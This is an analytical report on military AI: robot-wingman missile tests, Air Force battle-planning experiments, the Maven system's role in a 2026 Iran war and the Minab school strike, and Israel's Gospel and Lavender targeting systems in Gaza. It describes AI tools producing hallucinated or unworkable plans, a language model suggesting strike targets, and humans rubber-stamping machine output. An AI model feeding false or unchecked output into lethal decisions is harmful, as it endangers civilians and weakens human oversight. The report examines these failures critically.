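On 15 July 2026, the Air Force announced that a Fury had fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* calls the missile live, but an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that it was inert. The target existed only as data, so the test could not show whether the aircraft can tell a real enemy from a friend.

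New Atlas reports that Anduril's Lattice software searched for the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course. A supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then released the weapon. New Atlas attributes the need for a human order to an American combat protocol that forbids autonomous weapon release. The Pentagon's directive contains no such general ban, so the restriction is better understood as a rule of the CCA programme.

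The Air Force states that rule in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), a press release on DVIDS, the military's news service. It says the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who has command of the aircraft at all times. However, it also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying the tests confirmed that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

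The two statements are compatible if the parameters are narrow. If a pilot marks one enemy aircraft and the software chooses when to fire the missile and fires it, the pilot has still selected the target, and the CCA counts as semi-autonomous under the directive. But if the pilot's parameters covered any hostile aircraft inside a block of airspace for the next ten minutes, the software would select the target, and the Air Force would need approval from the Pentagon's senior reviewers. The July test, as New Atlas describes it, matches the first case.

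Command "at all times" also depends on a working radio link. A CCA that lost its link could follow its route or fly home, but it couldn't ask for permission to fire. To obey the rule, it would have to hold its fire, even if an enemy was about to shoot at the crewed fighter beside it. The release does not explain what a CCA would do in that situation.

While the link works, the delay for human approval matters little at long range. If two jets fly towards each other, each at 300 metres a second, the distance between them shrinks by 6 km during a ten-second decision. That is a tenth of the distance if they start 60 km apart, but all of it if they start 6 km apart. These illustrative numbers suggest why the Air Force's approval rule is less of a handicap with long-range missiles than in a close fight.

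The Vengeance fired its first AIM-120 in late November, also at a digital target over the Mojave (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*). It launched the missile from an internal bay, whereas the Fury carries its weapons under its wings. Carrying missiles inside makes the aircraft harder to detect by radar, which could help it survive at the leading edge of combat (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons*). Enemy jamming is also likely to be strongest there, so the aircraft best suited to such missions may be the one most likely to lose contact with its operator.

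### How the DASH experiments worked

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each round, software developers spent up to two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The rounds covered different parts of the job:

- **DASH-1, April 2025.** Five development teams, four from industry and one from the Air Force, built tools to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable. An action could be an attack, a rescue or a resupply. The battle managers first worked through a scenario without the tools and then through a similar one with them, according to Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.
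- **DASH-2, summer 2025.** Seven teams, six of them from industry, tackled a narrower problem, which was to choose the best available weapon for a given target. The official account is Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.
- **DASH-3, September 2025.** Seven teams again took part, this time with American, Canadian and British operators. They produced whole courses of action, including the route, fuel, timing and supporting forces. The official account is Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.
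- **MASH, May 2026.** This round joined the three earlier functions into one chain, with a program from a different team at each step. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint to Ensure Mission*, describes the software that passed data between them.

Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force, and her articles mostly quote people who helped run the experiments. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a less favourable account of DASH-2, based on remarks to reporters by Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments.

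| Round and source | People without the tools | Software, or people using it | Quality of the software's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, Henley | No absolute figures | Average decision time fell sevenfold; three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2, Henley | No absolute figures | Under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options | Accuracy on par with people's |
| DASH-2, Claude | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Not all workable |
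| DASH-3, Henley | About 19 minutes; 48% of options workable | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool |
| MASH, one captain quoted by Henley | 50 to 60 minutes for one task | Five or six tasks in the same time | No figure |

### Why the accounts of quality differ

The two accounts of DASH-2 could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Accuracy "on par" with people still allows for many bad plans if the people also made many. Claude argued that someone has to find them. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he cites a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. An officer in a hurry could easily miss such a mistake because the rest of the plan might look right.

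Henley writes that one change to an algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations in DASH-2 from 70 to more than 90 percent, but the team had not made that change in time. Breaking Defense calculated that the software was 400 times faster than people, measured in plans produced per second. By Claude's figures, the software took about 1/120 of the time and produced roughly three times as many plans.

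The 97 percent in DASH-3 is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent covers the human options overall. Several tools competed, so the best one probably scored well partly by luck, and Henley gives no score for the others. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

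The people had a harder time than the software. Ohlund's team deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, such as an odd electromagnetic signal or a disabled navy ship adrift, and pressed them to answer quickly. They often forgot or misremembered details from the roughly 20 pages they had to read beforehand. One had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. A fairer comparison would have given experienced officers the cleaned-up data and some problems from their normal work. The software was much faster and might still have won, but probably by a smaller margin in quality.

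The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The high score in DASH-3 is therefore not good evidence that the developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The other rounds also have weaknesses. In DASH-1, the battle managers used the software in their second scenario, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The MASH figure comes from one captain who compared his team's work with work from a week earlier. When Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, his team was still analysing the data.

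### What the planning times leave out

DASH measured how much time people spend on planning, which is part of the drawback of keeping them in the process, but not how much harm they prevent. *The Machine Staff*, published by War on the Rocks, explains that a "viable and tactically valid" plan is essentially one that could work with the fuel and forces available. A plan to bomb a bridge could meet that standard even if refugees were crossing it. The plan would count as a success for the software, and an officer who spent five minutes finding out about the refugees would only have increased the time recorded for humans.

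An experiment could measure both by hiding faults in some of the plans, such as an outdated map that leaves out a hospital, and counting how many the officers caught in one, five or twenty minutes. This would show how many mistakes each extra minute prevents. A DASH round in July 2026 moved slightly in this direction by changing the rules of engagement during the scenario, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*. The article gives no figures for speed or for the share of workable plans.

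Saving a lot of time on one step can also make little difference to the whole operation. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that forces can execute. If every step took 19 minutes, cutting this one to a single minute would shorten the process by about 7 percent. Automating the other steps would save more time, but mistakes could accumulate. If three programs worked in sequence, each independently right 90 percent of the time, and nobody corrected their mistakes, about 73 percent of the results would be sound. With 13 programs, only about 25 percent would be.

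Faster planning also moves the delay up the chain of command. Ohlund points out that an air battle manager lacks the authority to order a space or cyber attack and can only prepare options for a general who has it. If the staff sends up six proposals in the time it used to need for one, the general has a sixth of the time for each, unless the headquarters adds people with the authority to decide.

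War on the Rocks argues that headquarters should use AI to cut the staff who produce information while keeping most of those who coordinate it and answer for it. It also warns that officers may trust polished plans they did not build, and that an enemy could exploit this trust with decoys and false signals. The DASH results support cutting the first group of staff better than they support keeping the second, since the experiments were mostly about producing plans. But participants' comments suggest that experienced people still had work to do. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions".

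### How many machines one person can supervise

The Air Force would gain little from robot wingmen if each one needed its own full-time pilot. The published CCA tests do not show how many aircraft one person can direct. The July missile shot involved a single Fury. Flying several CCAs in formation mainly tests whether the software can coordinate them, since a person might give one order to the whole group.

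A rough estimate of how many CCAs one person can supervise depends on how often each aircraft needs a decision and how long each decision takes. If each needs a 15-second decision every two minutes, eight aircraft would occupy a person completely. A pilot who spends half the time flying a fighter could handle four.

Even four would be too many at the busiest moments, because decisions tend to arrive together. If all four CCAs found a target at once, the pilot would need a minute to deal with them, even if he or she ignored the fighter. In that minute, an enemy closing at 600 metres a second would come 36 km nearer. The number of aircraft a person can safely direct therefore depends on the busiest minute of the mission, and a trial over a quiet test range could overestimate that number.

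A related problem is how many plans one person can review. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours per problem and 50 hours for the whole set. In practice, the software would rank the solutions and the officer would look at the top few, so the software would have rejected almost all the options before a person saw any of them.

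The standard way to keep people in control is to require human approval before a machine uses lethal force. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano argue that this approval comes too late, because algorithms have by then positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They also accept that approving every intermediate step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose writing the commander's intent into the software as limits and weights. Slow-changing instructions, such as the aim of the mission, would always apply, while the commander could allow more or less freedom in quick reactions to local events.

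For a CCA, this might mean a firm rule never to leave a certain area, combined with wide freedom to dodge a missile. The pilot would then have fewer questions to answer. But Annett and Giordano report no trial of their model, and someone would still have to foresee which instructions will matter. If that person leaves something out, the pilot's final approval may be the only remaining chance to notice, and the pilot may have 15 seconds to decide.

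## Maven and American targeting in the Iran war

When the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, its forces used software that did in combat much of what the DASH tools had done in simulation. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, gathers intelligence and suggests targets and weapons to commanders. It does not use force itself. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry blame the school strike on old intelligence, haste, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much trust in the software.

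### From sensor feed to proposed strike

Project Maven began in 2017 with a narrow task. Intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and the Pentagon wanted image-recognition software to alert them when something of interest appeared. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that this idea was correct but insufficient. Analysts still had to work with PowerPoint slides and eight unconnected screens.

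The present system combines that work in one program. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the system draws on more than 150 data inputs. Air Force Times says these include satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence. KTVZ describes a demonstration in which Stanley showed how Maven identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider.

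Suppose a truck with a missile launcher drives out of a shed. The software and the staff would divide the work roughly like this:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks a shape in the video that resembles a launcher | An imagery specialist confirms or rejects it |
| Fusion | Places the sighting beside radar tracks, intercepted signals and older records | An analyst judges whether they all concern the same truck |
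| Ranking | Puts the truck on a list of possible targets, in order of priority | Targeting staff select it or leave it out |
| Weapon choice | Recommends a weapon and assembles a strike package | Targeting staff and lawyers check the weapon, the likely damage and the legality |
| Approval | Displays the proposal | A commander with engagement authority orders or refuses the strike |
| Launch | Shares the order and the target data | A crew fires |

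Some of these human steps are more binding than others. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets (Defense One, 2026), and commanders are accountable for the strikes they order. But requiring a person to select the target does not settle how long that person spends on the decision or what evidence they examine. Review by civilian-harm specialists had become routine in recent years but was never mandatory.

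Software finds the launcher in new video, but a fixed building may enter the process from a database entry that is years old, a difference that mattered in Iran. Planning staff turn the target database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for aircraft and ships. A mistake in the database can therefore pass through every later step without any sensor observing the building again.

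### Speed and staff

Official figures for how much Maven speeds up targeting are large but loosely defined. Stanley, who runs the office responsible for Maven, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that synchronising targeting in the Middle East now took hours instead of weeks. He did not explain which steps either figure covers.

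Officials involved in the Minab inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that staff in past conflicts took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how well they served the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, the officials said, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. A list assembled that quickly may still contain sites that have changed since someone last examined them.

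There is less evidence on staff numbers. Stanley said that in Iraq and Afghanistan "scaling operations meant scaling people", but he gave no figure for how many people Maven saves. He did report that the platform's user base had quadrupled and now exceeded 50,000. The Pentagon wants to extend its AI tools to more than three million users.

Those users include forward-deployed operators, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president, who can all see the same information. Maven lets junior staff prepare strikes faster and lets senior leaders see far more of what those staff are doing. Stanley gave no example of a president using it to intervene in an individual strike, though this shared access would make that easier.

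A shared system also gives an enemy a target. Early in the war, Iran targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles. Stanley did not say whether Maven depended on those centres. His office is installing Maven-linked equipment with forward units and plans portable data centres that can work without an outside connection.

### The campaign and the role of language models

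American forces had used AI to help plan strikes elsewhere before the Iran war. A report carried by Newswav describes Abdul-Rahman as the first known civilian to die in strikes that the military acknowledged carrying out with AI. He died in February 2024, when the United States made dozens of attacks on government-aligned forces and Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria.

The Iran campaign was much larger. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April, or about 340 a day. On the first day, American forces struck a target every 86 seconds on average.

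Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Stanley went further, crediting Maven and its companion platform with having "enabled" the strikes on all 13,000 targets. That total includes everything American forces hit and does not separate targets the software found from those that analysts had known for decades and merely looked up in Maven.

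Maven also contained Claude, the language model at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The number struck was close to this, but the targets were not necessarily the same. "Suggested" could mean that the model found new targets in the intelligence or ranked sites already in the database. The second seems more likely because planners had prepared the opening attack in advance, but the public evidence does not settle it.

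Language models add another risk because they can hallucinate. In September, three senior Democratic senators asked for investigations into an aborted operation that they linked to a hallucination in intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. The error at Minab was different because the description of the school was out of date.

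### Who could approve a strike

President Trump made the decision to start the war himself. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the final order reached the Pentagon at 3:38 pm Washington time on 27 February. California Insider's *How Operation Epic Fury Unfolded* quotes Caine as saying that Trump's words were "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck."

Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of CENTCOM, said in a video statement that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Senior commanders approved the first strikes, but public accounts do not show which ranks could approve which class of target, so it is unclear whether striking a building near civilians required more senior approval than striking a launcher in the desert.

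The procedures for the two main classes of target are better known. Planners choose deliberate targets, which are mostly fixed sites, in advance from a list that the United States has compiled over decades. CENTCOM maintains the list and military lawyers scrutinise it. Former military leaders told Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that human reviewers would normally look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Staff have to check a moving launcher much faster, before it drives away. The Minab site was a deliberate target, so it should have had the slower review.

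### What happened at Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds on 28 February. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. Counts of the dead differ:

- Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults, as Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported for CNN.
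- Klare gave more than 170 dead, mostly students.
- Amnesty International gave 155 dead, including 120 children, in a statement that Common Dreams published.
- The Los Angeles Times gave more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American. By 11 March, a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and The New York Times (2026) reported that CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), confirmed the main finding with its own sources.

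The change in the site was easy to see from above. Just Security puts the separation of the school from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers disappeared and three public entrances opened. Commercial satellite images suggest that the dividing walls were complete by 2017. The school had a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls decorated in blue and pink. It also had an online presence for years.

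At least one American analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility. Staff later worked from satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report described in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. That age is hard to reconcile with a commercial image from 2018, which already showed painted walls and a football pitch. Either the military's images were older than reported, or someone failed to recognise what they showed.

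The full findings remain unpublished. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial report in April, and CENTCOM kept it for further examination. By early July, the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the detailed assessment that usually follows an important strike. A US official said the investigation replaced that assessment, but Cohen quotes a source who thought the DIA could have worked alongside the investigators. The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that advisers to Hegseth told staff in October that they intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The House and Senate each drafted provisions to force its release.

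Trump said in July that old intelligence or a mistake was "possible", but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. They said the American failure to verify the target at Minab "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the investigators' report is not binding.

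### Old data, haste and trust in the software

Old data is the best-supported cause. The site was mislabeled long before Maven recommended it, and military experts told Semafor that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. But every large target database contains old entries, so staff are supposed to check them before a strike.

Accounts differ on why nobody caught the mistake. Officials in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that small failures had accumulated under time pressure and that people had missed several chances to notice it. Cohen's sources say senior commanders chose to bypass database warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these as repeated warnings to verify the intelligence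 again. If that is right, the system worked well enough to warn people about the data, and the commanders went ahead anyway.

Washington created most of the time pressure itself. Trump had asked for options in December, according to Caine, and the United States chose the day of the attack. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare a target with a recent satellite image, a team of 25 could check 1,000 targets in ten hours. The 15 minutes is a guess, and many targets would need longer, but even at an hour each the team could have finished within a few days. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as a rush to respond to an attack. CENTCOM's planners had weeks, while the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to question the computer's label.

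Hegseth had also cut about 90 percent of the staff on the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, and CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one. None of the remaining specialists reviewed the Minab site, partly because leaders had decided not to involve them in planning. A review would have included mapping the civilian surroundings and might well have revealed the school, though officials told the Los Angeles Times that this was uncertain.

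AI's role is more disputed. Semafor's sources argue that humans were to blame, because the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets and this was a known, fixed one. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. The Pentagon's investigators agree that the data was wrong before it reached Maven, but they also found that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information and had relied on it too much.

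The staff apparently assumed that Maven had performed a check that nobody had assigned to it, which is an unusual form of automation bias. Maven turned the site from a database entry into a recommended target for the first day without confirming that the entry was correct, and people who saw it on a polished list could easily believe that someone or something had verified it. Investigators found that confidence in the site's military status remained high throughout the process.

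The evidence therefore fits old data and a skipped check better than a failure of Maven's algorithms. Maven probably made the skipped check more likely, because staff trusted it and could use it to assemble a very long target list quickly. Defense One concludes that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. That describes the first day well, but commanders could have used the hours Maven saved to recheck the sites. Nearly all the accounts come from anonymous officials, and the officers who approved the target have an interest in blaming the software, just as Palantir has an interest in blaming the data. The full report could settle some of this if it includes the computer logs that investigators examined.

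### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April, while the investigators were at work, the Pentagon quietly approved a revised joint targeting doctrine, which sets out the procedures its forces use to choose what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018.

A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current practice, in which "a human initiates actions", with systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published in June.

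The Pentagon's assurance that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets is about current practice, so it can be accurate even if the chapter is right about the future. The assurance also depends on what counts as selecting. Maven recommended the Minab site and people approved it, so in the Pentagon's sense the people selected it. It would help to know how many of Maven's recommendations commanders rejected. If they rejected one in five, they were plainly choosing among them, but if they rejected one in a thousand, the software's ranking of the sites largely determined what American forces hit.

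Human monitoring could put commanders on the loop instead of in it, depending on how the Pentagon designs the system. At the pace of the war's first day, one person monitoring every strike would have 86 seconds for each. Ten people sharing the work would have about 14 minutes per strike, enough to look at a recent image but not to investigate thoroughly.

Elsewhere, though, the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. An appendix states that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, whatever tools they use. The new edition also has more guidance on reducing harm to civilians, although Hegseth had by then removed most of the staff who specialised in it. A spokesperson for the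 Joint Staff said the revision took several years, so the war with Iran may have had little influence on it.

### The September hearing and the case for automated checks

On 16 September 2026, five witnesses testified to members of Congress about military AI at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). They came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI.

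The Minab attack supports that warning, since people approved the strike and it still hit the school. Amnesty had already called the attack a "tragically foreseeable consequence" of weak measures against civilian harm. This criticism is mainly about staffing and procedure, and it would also apply to a target list compiled by hand.

A bill introduced in the House in July would instead require human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). It would also make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI. That second rule might not have helped at Minab, because the DIA's database was a source outside the AI and contained the mistake. A rule requiring recent and independent evidence would have fitted the case better.

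Several targeting experts think that more automation would reduce such errors. Software could compare each proposed target with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Under the new doctrine, AI is also expected to corroborate intelligence by comparing data from several platforms. Palantir has already added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for facts that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how serious they were.

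The argument is good for fixed targets. Suppose five of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and an automated check catches four of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct ones, for a total of about 54 flagged targets. Reviewing these for half an hour each would take a person 27 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. The school at Minab would have been a fairly easy case for such a check because it was visible in satellite images and on the internet.

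In this example, however, one wrong target remains among the 946 that the software did not flag. Staff may check those targets less carefully than before, which is the kind of overreliance on AI that Just Security warns about. CENTCOM's staff already believed that Maven was catching old data when it wasn't. Adding the function makes that belief more accurate but could also make a missed error harder to notice.

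Retired General Joseph Votel, who once led CENTCOM, favours using AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction was between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. An automated check counts as support, since it can only hold a strike back. Its value would depend on what commanders have to do when it flags a target. If Cohen's sources are right, CENTCOM's commanders had warnings about old intelligence before the war and could approve the targets anyway. A new warning would be harder to ignore if Maven withheld the target until a named officer had reviewed current evidence and signed for it.

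## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded with an air campaign so intense that it used up their pre-war target list within days, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*. Two systems helped the IDF find more targets. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings, and Lavender reportedly scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

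Like Maven, the two systems don't fire weapons, and the IDF says a commander approves every strike. But before an officer considered a particular house, the military had already decided who counted as a target, how many bystander deaths to allow and how much checking to require. Those decisions probably affected the outcome more than the individual approvals did.

### How the two systems work

The Gospel, which the IDF first used in an operation in Gaza in May 2021, combines separate sets of intelligence data and suggests buildings or other objects for an analyst to examine. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military at the time, said that Israel had previously produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures count proposed targets, not strikes.

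Lavender is more controversial because it marks people. The main account comes from Yuval Abraham, in *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation for the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers, whom he did not name, who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. Together with a lecture and a book by Israeli intelligence commanders, their accounts suggest that the system works roughly like this:

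1. Engineers give the software data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.
2. The software learns which characteristics these people share. The book's examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.
3. It looks for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
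4. The military chooses a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.
5. Other programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, track the marked people and alert an officer when they enter their family homes.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist in Berlin, calls the scoring method positive-unlabeled learning. Developers of such a system have a list of known members but none of people known to be uninvolved. They can therefore test fairly easily how many known members the software finds, but not how many civilians it wrongly marks.

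War can also give civilians some of these characteristics. People who flee their homes change address and may lose their phones or borrow a relative's, so their scores could rise even though they have nothing to do with Hamas. The training data may have added to the problem. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

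### Moving the score threshold

Suppose the software scores 30,000 members of armed groups and 1 million people who belong to none. The numbers in this example are invented to show how a threshold works.

| Threshold | Members marked | Others wrongly marked | Total marked | Share wrongly marked | Members missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10% | 12,000 |
| 80 | 22,500 | 10,000 | 32,500 | 31% | 7,500 |
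| 70 | 25,500 | 30,000 | 55,500 | 54% | 4,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 adds 12,500 people to the list, and 8,000 of them (64 percent) belong to no armed group. The error rate is much higher among the additions than in the original list because most members of armed groups already score above 90, while the rest of the population is so large that even 1 percent of it is 10,000 people. An officer who reviews one name at a time might not notice any difference.

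A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at his unit to bring more. Lavender's list peaked at 37,000 people. B. also said that Lavender started to mark police officers and civil defence workers when the military broadened its definition of a Hamas operative. It is unclear which rank had the authority to change the threshold.

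The best-known figure for Lavender's error rate, 10 percent, comes from an internal check. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that it had correctly identified 90 percent as affiliated with Hamas. According to Abraham's sources, the army then approved the system for general use.

Ten percent of 37,000 people is 3,700, but the sample is weak evidence that the rate applies to all of them. If staff drew the sample at a high threshold, the error rate would have been higher at lower thresholds, as in the example. The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, which could include people who did not fight. No outside body has audited the result.

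### The twenty-second check

Abraham's sources said that after the sample, officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. For suspected junior militants, they only had to confirm that the target was a man, because the army assumed that the groups' military wings had no women. B. could usually tell from the voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

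Spending longer on the same check would not have shown an officer that the software had marked a man by mistake. B. said the most common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. To catch that error, the officer would have had to find out who was now using the phone.

This differs from automation bias, because these officers say that they knew about the errors and that the army told them to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order.

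Some of them defended the policy. One argued that an intelligence officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior fighter. Spending an hour checking each of the 37,000 people would have taken 200 analysts, working ten hours a day, more than two weeks. B. also trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Consistency is a reasonable argument for using software, but software will also consistently apply a threshold that was set carelessly.

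The army also saved time after the strikes. In earlier wars, it had checked whether it had killed the intended person and how many civilians had died. Abraham's sources said it stopped these checks for junior targets, so it lost a way to test whether the 90 percent figure was accurate in practice.

### Limits on civilian deaths

The military also decided in advance how many civilians each strike could put at risk. The strongest evidence for this is the New York Times investigation, published in December 2024, which drew on dozens of military documents and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other sources. It reported these limits:

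| Period or order | Civilians whom strikes could put at risk |
|---|---|
| Earlier operations | Usually none; sometimes up to five; rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023, 1:00 pm | Up to 20 per strike, with approval by a mid-ranking officer |
| 8 October 2023, 10:50 pm | Up to 500 a day across all strikes |
| Two days later | No daily limit |
| From November 2023 | Half the previous limit per strike for low-ranking targets |

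The order of 7 October let the military bomb ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, not only when they were alone outside, according to *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*, a Reuters report carried by GMA News. Under the daily limit, officers could have approved only 25 strikes that each put 20 civilians at risk. IDF sources called that limit a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, thought mid-level officers might have read it as a quota.

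Abraham's sources gave similar figures of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, though B. said the number fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The sources said the army several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a battalion or brigade commander. One put the figure at about 300 for the strike on Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

Two attempts to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Islamic Jihad, show how much these policies mattered. In 2014, before attacking his house, the IDF telephoned his neighbours and gave a warning known as a "roof knock". These warnings let everyone escape unhurt, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, the IDF gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting. The strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby.

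### Estimating who was in the house

A limit of 20 protects people only if the military knows roughly how many are inside a house. According to Abraham's sources, software estimated this by reducing the house's pre-war population by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had supposedly left, the software counted five people in a house with ten registered residents.

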